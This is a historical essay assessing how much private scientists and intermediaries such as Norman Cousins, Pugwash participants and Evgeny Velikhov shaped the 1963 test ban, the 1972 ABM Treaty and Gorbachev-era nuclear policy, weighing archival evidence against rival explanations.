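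A week later William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Geneva disarmament conference a different version, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*. Foster said that Kuznetsov had rejected inspection altogether at both meetings, and that it was Dean who had mentioned "a small number" in October, without giving a figure. The two versions of what Kuznetsov said cannot both be right, and the difference bears on Cousins's role. If Dean was right, Khrushchev had settled on two or three inspections five weeks before Cousins arrived. If Foster was right, Khrushchev changed his position between 7 November and 19 December, a period that includes Cousins's visit.

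On either account, Dean's "small number" is the most likely source of the error. Soviet negotiators had offered about three inspections in earlier talks, so an official in Moscow who read that the Americans wanted a small number could easily have assumed they meant three. But this doesn't fully explain the error, because Foster told the conference that after the November meeting a member of the Soviet mission had repeated "eight to ten" to Dean's interpreter, who confirmed it. The mission therefore had the right figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. Either the correction never reached Khrushchev or his advisers took it for an opening bid. Taking it for a bid would have been reasonable, because Kennedy privately authorised Foster to settle for five when the two sides met in January.

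Zhukov gave Cousins another explanation, that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Rusk heard this third-hand, and Zhukov had a motive to blame the Americans. The dates are also odd. In Rusk's memorandum, Zhukov complains that Kennedy had rejected an offer of three inspections and three monitoring stations, but Khrushchev did not send Kennedy that offer until after Cousins had seen him. Zhukov may have meant Dean's refusal in November, or Cousins may have mixed in something he heard later. Wiesner could well have made an incautious remark, but this is weak evidence that he did.

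Dean and Wiesner both worked for the government, so the mistake about numbers probably came from careless talk by officials. None of the evidence connects it to a meeting of private scientists. The mistake still did harm. According to Wittner, Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, similarly guessed in his *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5* that the Soviet military might have "reluctantly agreed" to three inspections because Khrushchev sincerely expected them to bring a treaty.

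### The sealed stations

A meeting of private scientists caused a different misunderstanding. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants signed a statement supporting sealed seismic stations, known as "black boxes", that would need no foreign staff on Soviet territory. In his December letter, Khrushchev treated the boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted.

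Kennedy told him this was wrong on both counts. Kennedy had heard that the idea was Soviet, and the Americans who signed had spoken only for themselves, without consulting responsible officials. None of them was a seismologist. Soviet scientists often came in official delegations, and Khrushchev may have assumed that the Americans did too.

Mikoyan put the idea to Rusk on 30 November, about ten weeks after the London meeting. Rusk doubted that unstaffed instruments could tell a test from an earthquake, but said he would welcome Soviet evidence. In December Khrushchev named three places in the Soviet Union where the stations could go. Kennedy answered that the stations would be most useful in the main earthquake zones, and that all three places were outside them. He asked for several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce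 the number needed on Soviet soil. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three stations he had proposed.

Officials then worked on the details. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks of January 1963 records that over ten meetings they exchanged a Soviet list of 73 existing seismic stations, American suggestions for automatic stations inside the United States, proposed sites in the Soviet Union, and measurements of background noise at sites each side favoured. The Soviet side broke off the talks on 31 January, with the dispute over inspections unresolved. By April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, considered the remaining disagreement about the stations "fairly narrow".

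Few ideas discussed at Pugwash can be traced into government so clearly, but Pugwash may not have changed anyone's mind. If Kennedy's information was correct and the proposal was originally Soviet, the London meeting made a Soviet idea somewhat more respectable in the West. The Americans held that the boxes could only supplement inspections, and Dean remained "highly skeptical" of the Pugwash reports.

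### Cousins's second trip and the speech at American University

With the negotiations stuck, Rusk and other officials encouraged Cousins to go back to Moscow. Wittner reports that Kennedy talked to him for 80 minutes on 12 March and telephoned the day before he left. A White House tape is evidence of this trip that does not depend on Cousins. On the tape, transcribed in the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk* and others, the president's brother Robert describes a visit from Dobrynin in which they first discussed Cousins's wish to see Khrushchev.

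Khrushchev received Cousins at his country retreat for about six hours. Cousins remembered him as angry and suspicious, but said that he finally accepted Kennedy's explanation that the dispute over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding", and that the next move was up to Kennedy. Kennedy had used the same phrase in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, which Thompson handed to Dobrynin on 11 April. Kennedy was therefore sending Khrushchev the explanation by two routes in the same month, and if it calmed him, no one can tell whether Cousins or the written message was responsible.

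The plan that led to the treaty also went through official channels. In the same message Kennedy suggested sending a senior personal representative to Moscow, an idea that Thompson had already tried out on Dobrynin. In a *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* dated 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan (1963) then proposed to Khrushchev that "very senior representatives" go to Moscow with the authority to negotiate a test ban with him directly. They also lowered their demand to seven inspections. Khrushchev received the letter on 24 April, and that summer the three governments did roughly what it proposed. None of these papers shows that Cousins was involved in the plan.

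Cousins's influence is much easier to see in Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June. After returning from Moscow, Cousins urged the president to make a dramatic appeal to the Russian people. He repeated the advice in a letter of 30 April, asking for "the most important single speech" of the presidency. The letter is in the papers of Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter. On 1 June Cousins sent a 16-page draft. Burr and Montford find some of his language in the final text, including the hope of making the world "safe for diversity".

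Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Cold War. He announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did, and that American, British and Soviet representatives would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. Sorensen and a few advisers had prepared the speech without involving the State Department, the CIA or the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff. Arthur Schlesinger, another Kennedy aide, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. This supports the view that it took an outsider to suggest one, though Schlesinger had little reason to speak well of the department.

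*Dr. Allen Pietrobon Publishes "Norman Cousins"* (Trinity Washington University, 2022) goes further. The university's summary of the biography by Pietrobon, a historian, credits Cousins with "a major role in getting the Limited Test Ban Treaty signed" and with writing the American University speech. The major role is arguable, but the claim that he wrote the speech is too strong, since Kuznick, who admires Cousins just as much, names Sorensen as the author. Pietrobon's earlier work on the treaty, *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (2016), uses the term "Track II" in its title. The term fits the Dartmouth meetings better than the trips to Moscow, where Cousins acted as a back channel for Kennedy.

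| Claim about Cousins | Support in archives, apart from his own account |
|---|---|
| He carried a message from Kennedy in December 1962 | None in Rusk's memorandum |
| Khrushchev told him in December that he wanted a test ban "right away" | None; Rusk recorded only Zhukov's views on testing |
| His visit led to Khrushchev's letter of 19 December | The timing; earlier Soviet proposals count against it |
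| The governments took his April trip seriously | The White House tape of 5 April |
| Khrushchev accepted the "honest misunderstanding" | Kennedy's message confirms the phrase, but not Khrushchev's answer |
| He proposed the speech of 10 June | His letter in Sorensen's papers |
| He supplied some of its language | His draft of 1 June and the wording they share |

### A treaty without inspectors

Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, speaking in East Berlin, he called for a ban on all but underground tests, which he had refused to consider until late that spring. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks quotes Harriman's report that Khrushchev "would not permit any inspection" and had withdrawn his offer of two or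 three. Harriman and Hailsham said for the record that they would have preferred a full ban, but agreed to negotiate a limited one. The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later.

All the work on inspections and sealed stations therefore went into a treaty that the governments did not sign. Cousins had spent much of his April visit repairing the quarrel over the number of inspections, which stopped mattering in July when Khrushchev accepted a limited ban. Khrushchev did not need an intermediary to bring him that idea, because Western leaders had already proposed it. Eisenhower offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, Kennedy and Macmillan offered another in September 1961, and the United States and Britain presented a draft of the limited treaty in August 1962. The remaining question is why Khrushchev agreed in the summer of 1963.

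The speech is a plausible cause of Khrushchev's change of position, which came within about three weeks of it. Burr and Montford think that secret correspondence among the three leaders, followed by the speech, "broke the ice". According to a CIA report of 11 June, a Soviet official at an international organisation had told an American source that the speech improved the prospects for a test ban. But the official also expected the two sides to solve the inspection problem easily, so he wasn't predicting the treaty that they reached. The speech cannot have caused the Moscow talks, since Kennedy announced in it that the three governments had already agreed to hold them.

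The Soviet Union's open quarrel with China is a rival explanation that fits the timing equally well. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in talks with the Soviet leadership at about the same time as Harriman. On 18 July Harriman cabled that he was "beginning to piece together a logical theory". He thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty so that China would be alone in refusing. Lidia Gromyko, the foreign minister's wife, said much the same to the American ambassador at a reception, telling him the treaty would let Moscow call China to account when it tested a bomb. Her remark is the closest thing to Soviet testimony about motive in these American files.

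This evidence needs some care, however, because Kennedy had wanted a test ban partly to restrain China, and American officials were ready to see the same motive in Khrushchev. When Harriman probed him about the Chinese bomb, Khrushchev showed little interest and said that having nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". He may still have wanted to embarrass China without fearing its weapons. The CIA also thought that he wanted to discourage other countries from getting the bomb and to relax tension in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. Soviet officials worried in particular about West Germany, which might have gained a share in nuclear weapons through a proposed NATO fleet.

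Other pressures explain why the governments wanted a ban, but not why they agreed on this one in July. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders and made the talks more urgent, but they still disagreed about inspectors, and eight months of deadlock followed. Macmillan had pressed Eisenhower for a ban in 1959 and urged Kennedy in December 1961 to approach Khrushchev. Kennedy thought then that a personal appeal would limit his freedom to test, so the joint letter of April 1963 was closer to Macmillan's approach than to Kennedy's earlier one. The documents are stronger evidence of Macmillan's influence on the Moscow mission than of Cousins's.

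Public fear of fallout had been building since 1954 and helps explain why the treaty banned only some tests. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, a talk at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, von Hippel (2025) gives this fear most of the credit for the treaty, which he calls "an environmental, not an arms-control" treaty. He points to a survey that looked for radioactive strontium in the baby teeth of children in St Louis. Khrushchev likewise thought that a limited ban satisfied world opinion. Protest alone was not enough, since the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 despite it. But it gave them a reason to stop the tests that people could see and measure, even while they disagreed about the others.

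Cousins is also part of this explanation, because in 1957 he helped found SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, and wrote the newspaper advertisement that launched its campaign against testing. Wittner counts this public work as part of Cousins's contribution to the treaty. It may have mattered more than his trips to Moscow, but its influence is harder to attribute to him because thousands of other people were also campaigning.

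If Cousins had stayed at home, the three governments would probably still have signed a limited ban. They already had a draft text, an agreement to meet in Moscow and their own motives for a treaty. But Kennedy might not have given the speech, or might have been less generous towards the Russians in it, and Khrushchev might then have taken longer to accept or asked for more in return. In Moscow, Khrushchev was pressing for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Harriman and Hailsham managed to put this off, which could have been harder if relations had been worse that summer. Cousins may therefore have affected the treaty's timing and terms, a much weaker claim than Kuznick's view that he made the thaw possible.

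After the signing, a citizens' committee campaigned for the treaty in the United States at Kennedy's request. Cousins planned much of the campaign and debated the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent, on television. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Approval needed two-thirds, so fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. The administration had also won over the Joint Chiefs, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty, by promising them an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring of other countries. Given those promises, the treaty would very likely have passed without the committee, though perhaps by fewer votes.

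## The 1972 missile-defence treaty: did Pugwash change Soviet minds?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost defenceless against each other's missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). A 1974 amendment cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

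Eight years before the 1972 treaty, Soviet scientists had thought a ban on missile defences hardly worth discussing. Several writers believe that American scientists persuaded them otherwise at Pugwash and related meetings, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. Scholars have examined this claim more closely than any other about Pugwash, partly because it requires two separate acts of persuasion.

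### The argument against defences

American scientists had two main objections to missile defence, and the two were connected. They thought it would lead each side to build more warheads, as McNamara also argued, and that it would give an advantage to whichever country struck first in a crisis.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80 per cent of the other's. Without defences, the victim would still have 200 warheads, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither country gains by attacking. Now suppose each country has interceptors that can stop 300 warheads. They do little for a country that waits, because 700 warheads from a full attack would still get through. But a country that attacks first faces only 200 warheads in return and can stop them all. If either country's leaders think war is coming anyway, they have a reason to start it,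 and each side knows this about the other.

Either country can restore deterrence by building more weapons. In an invented example, a country needs to get 200 warheads past its rival's 300 interceptors, which never miss, so 500 warheads must survive an attack. If only a fifth survive, the country needs to start with 2,500, and so has a reason to build 1,500 more than it would need if its rival had no interceptors.

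Soviet scientists had serious answers to this. Their country had suffered terribly in the Second World War, and a weapon that could only shoot down other weapons seemed to them plainly good. One of them, Anatoly Blagonravov, told American colleagues in 1967 that engineers would keep improving the range and accuracy of missiles whether or not the other side had defences, though he conceded that defences might affect how many missiles a country built. The Americans replied that their government was already putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences. Even Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and a firm opponent of missile defence, thought defences might be useful if both sides agreed to give up all their missiles, because they could then stop the few that one side had secretly kept.

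### From Udaipur to Sochi

At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the leader of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, argued that his country should have missile defences. That year he also heard Jack Ruina, an American engineer, call for a ban on them.

That June the discussion moved to a smaller group. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, had obtained Ford Foundation money for meetings between American and Soviet specialists, and Millionshchikov had secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The first meeting, held off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lasted two weeks and covered missile defence, among other subjects, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's archive. Millionshchikov visited Cambridge again in February 1965. These meetings gave the Americans much more time with him than a large conference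 could.

British Pugwash reports that Millionshchikov later recorded that he had privately come round to the American view during a Pugwash meeting in 1964. Two American scientists who knew him also thought he had become more sympathetic that year. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* says that Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, also changed his mind, and that the two men helped to persuade their government.

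Other Soviet scientists dated the change later. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter in which a committee of them recalled that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. This account is useful because it comes from the Soviet side, but the committee was writing to American scientists after Reagan had announced SDI and had an obvious reason to remind them of their old argument.

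### Three days in Moscow

The best evidence of what Soviet scientists were saying before the treaty is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential American record of a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Before the meeting, Doty wrote to Millionshchikov that he and his colleagues feared "a new round in the strategic arms race", in a letter now among Doty's papers on the meeting. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records Millionshchikov telling the Americans that he remembered Ruina's 1964 proposal, and that the Soviet side had opposed it and had not even thought it necessary to analyse it. He said a ban on defences alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves".

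He said the Americans had changed their minds, because they were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. He did not say that he had changed his own mind since then. Another Soviet participant, Vladimir Khvostov, pointed out that Moscow had been proposing this joint discussion for years. Wiesner accepted the point, so the Soviet scientists had reason to think the Americans had moved towards them.

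This does not refute the story of a private conversion in 1964. Soviet officials were in the room, and a scientist who had come to doubt his government's policy would be unlikely to say so in front of them. He might well present the new position as an American concession. The agenda also suggests that Millionshchikov's position had shifted. The Soviet side had proposed discussing ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin", and when Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he really meant this, he said yes. But wanting thin defences is different from wanting none, and nothing in the record suggests that his colleagues were convinced. Aleksandr Shchukin repeated the argument that improving defences was perfectly moral, and said that a system too thin to affect the strategic balance would be a "cobweb". Artsimovich, the other supposed convert, said only that Soviet scientists did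 not distinguish between thin and thick systems.

Millionshchikov also said that if he recommended the Americans' questions to one of his leaders, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to be caught without answers. This lends some support to Rotblat's later inference that Millionshchikov was taking the American case to people in government, since in December 1967, at least, he was thinking about how he would do so. The participants also had lunch with Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy, who had access to the political leadership and later argued for deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet offensive forces.

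Some of the Americans' suggestions resemble the treaty's terms. Doty thought that each side might keep the same small number of interceptors and radars, and the treaty set equal numbers. George Rathjens asked whether to treat the defence of missile fields separately from the defence of cities, and the treaty allowed a site at a missile field. But competent negotiators would probably have thought of both ideas without help.

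The meeting was a less reliable guide to Soviet policy. Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was behaving as it was in Vietnam, yet his government signed one before the war ended. Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal, but less than five years later Millionshchikov's memo listed six agreements that had drawn on Pugwash proposals.

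Millionshchikov finally opposed missile defence in public at the Pugwash conference in Sochi in October 1969. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki a month later, and British Pugwash describes the two events in sequence. The speech cannot explain the talks, because Moscow had already said in mid-1968 that it was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. If Millionshchikov influenced his government, he did so earlier and in private.

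### How the idea travelled

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits an "epistemic community" with making the argument orthodox in Washington. The term refers to a network of specialists who share a body of knowledge and a view of what governments should do about it. No one had fought a war between nuclear powers, so leaders had no experience to guide them and depended on the specialists' theories. The specialists developed some of these theories at a seminar run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1960. Evangelista lists Doty, Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy among its participants. Bundy and Wiesner then joined Kennedy's White House, and by 1967 McNamara, as secretary of defense, was arguing against a heavy missile defence.

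In Adler's account, American specialists developed the idea, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty. Pugwash fits this account as one of the ways the idea reached Moscow. Specialists who held government posts could also make the argument to Soviet officials directly. Kissinger had access to both channels, first as a Harvard professor at the Moscow meeting of December 1967 and then, thirteen months later, as Nixon's national security adviser.

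In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to examine why Soviet leaders listened to networks such as Pugwash. He concludes that these networks sometimes played a crucial part in encouraging Moscow to choose a moderate policy over a hard-line one, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

The structure of the Soviet state helped the Soviet scientists in Pugwash. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for officials' attention, whereas prominent Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership. They also had few people to persuade. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, his prime minister Alexei Kosygin and a small arms control commission made the main decisions that led to the treaty, and Pugwash scientists had personal or institutional ties to several of these people. Evangelista also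 found that the leadership noticed a quarrel at a 1967 Pugwash conference, where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them.

Evangelista found much less evidence of what the scientists actually told the leaders. He argues, among other things, that someone must have explained the strategic reasons for limiting defences to Soviet leaders, because they later gave those reasons both in public and in private messages to Washington. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* for Physics Today, thought he had weighed the networks carefully against other explanations. But the leaders' language is weak evidence of what they believed, because a government that wants an agreement has good reason to use the other side's arguments whether or not it accepts them.

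### Martin's six claims

In 2022 Rani Martin, a researcher studying whether philanthropists should pay for unofficial diplomacy, re-examined Evangelista's evidence. She divided the usual case for such talks into six claims and judged how well the ABM story supported each.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Martin's finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They produce new policy ideas | No evidence | The Americans already opposed missile defence and came to persuade |
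| They change what participants want | Strong evidence | Millionshchikov's change of view in 1964 |
| Participants would not have changed otherwise | Weak evidence | Reading American journals was a poor substitute, but some Soviet citizens who never attended reached the same view |
| Participants bring their governments round | Weak evidence | They had access to leaders, but little is known of what they said |
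| They build trust and let governments share information | Strong evidence of trust between scientists, none of information-sharing | Scientists met repeatedly, but the governments did not use Pugwash to exchange plans |
| They promote solutions that both sides can accept | Weak evidence | The treaty improved relations, but the scientists' part in it is uncertain |

The finding that participants changed their minds is sound, but the minutes of December 1967 make the date less certain than Martin suggests and complicate her explanation. She thinks Soviet scientists found their American colleagues more persuasive than any article or official because they had come to trust them and could question them at length. But these Americans were close to their own government. Officials from the State Department and the US disarmament agency had met them in Washington on 5 December to prepare for the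 trip. According to one participant's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the specialists on the Soviet Union there thought the most useful result would be to bring Moscow into official talks. Franklin Long, who went on the trip, still sat on the president's science advisory committee, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

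Doty told the Soviet side that his group had good contacts in government and that its views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's. His hosts could therefore treat the argument as a message from Washington. That may have made it more valuable to them, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the scientists achieved as private citizens.

Martin gives influence on the government a weak rating because the evidence does not show whether any Soviet technical advisers still thought missile defences could work when SALT began. If all of them had told Soviet leaders that defences would not work, the leaders would have lost almost nothing by giving them up. Leaders who wanted an agreement would then have signed even if nobody had warned them that defences were destabilising. If some advisers still hoped to build a defence that worked, the leaders would have needed a strong reason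 to give it up, and the scientists' warning would have been crucial. Evangelista believes that some advisers did still have this hope. Martin considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

Soviet hope for missile defence had not disappeared completely. The treaty provided for further discussion if either side developed defences based on "other physical principles", and the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* traces this provision to a powerful laser that the Soviet Union was testing at Saryshagan in Kazakhstan. The head of the laser project had relatives in the highest Soviet circles. But Soviet leaders could have despaired of interceptors while still hoping for a laser, and so given up the interceptors at little loss and kept the laser programme for later.

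American estimates support the more pessimistic view of interceptors. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a memorandum of May 1969, summarises an argument that the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm a far larger Soviet defence than American intelligence agencies expected. Soviet engineers could probably see the same problem, though this does not show what they told Brezhnev.

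### Objections and replies

When Martin published her study online, a reader asked how she could call the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy if there was an even chance that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway. The objection is a good one, because her own odds imply at most a 50 per cent chance that the scientists were decisive. The true figure must be lower, since leaders who needed persuading might have heard the same argument from American officials. If there was an even chance that the officials would have persuaded them, the figure falls to 25 per cent. That chance of having made the difference to a major treaty would still be remarkable for such cheap meetings, but it does not justify saying that they did.

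A historian of arms control asked whether Martin thought the Pugwash talks had been necessary for the treaty or merely helpful. She replied that they had not been necessary, because Soviet negotiators might have accepted an American proposal without them, although she thought this unlikely. But she thought Pugwash may have been necessary for Moscow's willingness to propose extensive limits itself and pursue them with enthusiasm.

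The historian also worried that Martin had chosen a famous success. Martin answered that she wanted to find out how much such talks could achieve at their best, and did not mean the case to be typical. She largely agreed with the historian on a third point. The two governments had signed an agreement on offensive missiles at the same time, which may have mattered more than the ABM Treaty, and she thought Pugwash had very little influence on it.

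Finally, the historian referred her to research arguing that many American policymakers never accepted that the two countries should remain vulnerable to each other. The treaty's history lends support to this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, senior officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat. The Archive's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes how, after 1972, the US Air Force still planned massive strikes on Moscow's missile defences at the start of a nuclear war. If Washington could sign the treaty without fully accepting the theory of mutual vulnerability behind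 it, Moscow could have done the same.

### Other reasons for Moscow to sign

Cost is one such reason. Evangelista thinks the expense of the arms race and memories of the Second World War pushed the Soviet Union towards restraint more than the United States. But a government that only wants to save money can stop building defences without a treaty. It needs one if it also wants its rival to stop.

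By 1969 Moscow had good reason to want limits on missile defence. In March the Nixon administration announced Safeguard, a twelve-site system to defend American missile fields and partly protect the population from a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. A Soviet leader who had never heard the scientists' argument could still see the attraction of trading a doubtful Soviet defence for limits on a potentially better American one. According to the National Security Archive's study of the strike plans, the wish to avoid a worse missile race gave Moscow a "powerful impetus" to enter the talks. The scientists had also warned that defences would lead to more missiles, but Soviet planners could see this without Pugwash by watching the Americans add warheads.

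Even Evangelista accepts that Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control success for its own sake. This helps explain why they were willing to bargain, but leaders who really believed in missile defence would probably have sought that success elsewhere. Parity helps explain the timing. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and an agreement would have locked in its inferiority. By the end of the decade it had largely caught up.

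The most serious rival to the Pugwash explanation is that American officials made the same argument through official channels, starting just as early. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that William Foster proposed on 16 January 1964, the month of the Udaipur conference, that both sides renounce large missile defences (cited in Nazarkin 2021, *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*). In April 1967 the Washington Post journalist Roberts (1967) reported that the two governments were embarking on missile talks, which the United States had sought after discovering that the Soviet Union was deploying defences. That June McNamara made the argument to Kosygin in person. Kosygin rejected it, according to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

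In 1967, Kosygin refused even after hearing the argument from a senior American. The Soviet position changed over the next few years, and pressure from Soviet scientists at home is a plausible reason. But Safeguard and nuclear parity also came in those years, and once SALT began, American negotiators could make their case at every session. The evidence does not show how much each of these contributed.

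The scientists probably played a limited role, making the leadership more comfortable with a concession that it already had several reasons to make. Martin similarly thinks that their chance to matter came because leaders were already inclined towards the policy. Without them, Moscow might have asked for larger defences or taken longer to agree, but it would more likely than not have accepted some limit.

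She also doubts that the treaty did much directly to slow the arms race. Neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full attack by the other, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. The United States completed its site at Grand Forks in 1975 and closed it within months.

The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew under President George W. Bush. Pugwash (2002) attributed the decision partly to a small, well-placed group of missile-defence supporters in Congress, who had campaigned against the treaty during the 1990s. Bush went ahead despite objections from Russia, China and many American allies.

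## Soviet and American scientists in the Gorbachev years

In the 1960s, American scientists had argued against missile defence and Soviet scientists had needed persuading. These roles reversed after President Reagan announced SDI in March 1983. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, founded a Committee of Soviet Scientists, partly to make the same argument to the US government, according to a 1989 article in Physics Today. Three years later he was advising the Soviet leader, and with his help American seismologists were recording tremors about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. Nobody disputes that they were there, but it is harder to establish what their presence changed.

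### How Velikhov reached Gorbachev

Velikhov worked on powerful lasers, which interested the Soviet armed forces. His friend Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Academy's Space Research Institute, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that this work quickly put Velikhov in touch with the people who ran the weapons industry. Velikhov became a vice-president of the Academy in 1978 and advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Around 1980, before Reagan proposed SDI, he took part in a review of a similar Soviet plan to put missile interceptors into orbit. The reviewers rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable.

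Velikhov was also learning about arms control from Americans. *An appreciation* (2025), by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, who were his friends, describes how he joined Pugwash and the smaller study group that Paul Doty had started. There he and the American physicist Richard Garwin discussed cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and later to 1,000, when the two countries together had about 50,000. In December 1984 the Central Committee asked Velikhov to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member, on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev after the trip, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

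The obituary also says that Velikhov and Gorbachev had been friends since their student days. Neither account says that Pugwash brought them together. Velikhov got ideas and American contacts from the scientists' meetings, but he owed his access to Gorbachev to his weapons work and perhaps to their friendship. His American colleagues could not have planned on that access. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, told an interviewer that they "had never heard of Gorbachev" and only hoped that the Soviet scientists they met had influence (von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*).

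Doctors had similar access to the Soviet leadership. Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, whose patients included Soviet leaders, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) with several colleagues. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Lown, Bernard*, Lown recalls that Chazov expected politics to take over the movement and ruin both their careers. Chazov agreed to join in March 1980 after many hours of argument, and late in 1981 he talked about nuclear war on Soviet television. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and in February 1987 Lown spoke for the doctors at a meeting with Gorbachev in the Kremlin. This is good evidence that the doctors had access, but not that they changed a decision.

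### Eighteen months without Soviet tests

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the announcement, which his government circulated at the United Nations, Gorbachev promised to keep the moratorium until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped testing. He extended it by three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In May he extended it to August and cited the Chernobyl accident as a warning, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban* reported. In August he extended it to the end of the year. After the United States tested a weapon on 3 February 1987, Moscow declared itself no longer bound and resumed testing that month.

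The Center for Defense Information, a Washington organisation run partly by retired officers, could claim to have asked for the moratorium. In January 1985, after Reagan's officials had turned it down, the group wrote to the Soviet leader Konstantin Chernenko to propose a halt to nuclear tests. Chernenko died in March. In April Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, brought the group an undated, unsigned telegram in reply. Two days later the Soviet news agency Tass announced a moratorium and credited the group with urging it. The Los Angeles Times reported all this at the time in *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

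The order of events fits the claim, and the credit came from the government that made the decision. But Gorbachev was trying to win over Western antinuclear campaigners, and he lost nothing by praising some of them. The telegram said only that a halt "could" begin if other nuclear powers accepted it. Gorbachev dropped that condition in July, and the group's letter does not explain why. He also had the example of Khrushchev, who had stopped Soviet tests in 1958, and Eisenhower had followed. In his review of Evangelista's book, Herbert Abrams, who had helped to found IPPNW, called the moratorium "at least in part" a product of outside individuals and groups.

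Soviet records are more informative about why the moratorium lasted. On 24 March 1986 Gorbachev met a few colleagues to discuss ending it. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's notes of the meeting (1986), he regretted having to end the moratorium because it had brought a large political gain and exposed the West's unwillingness to disarm. In an August report held in the Reagan Library, US government analysts likewise judged that he thought the political benefits outweighed any military risk. They noted that he had drawn attention to messages of support from Americans and other Westerners.

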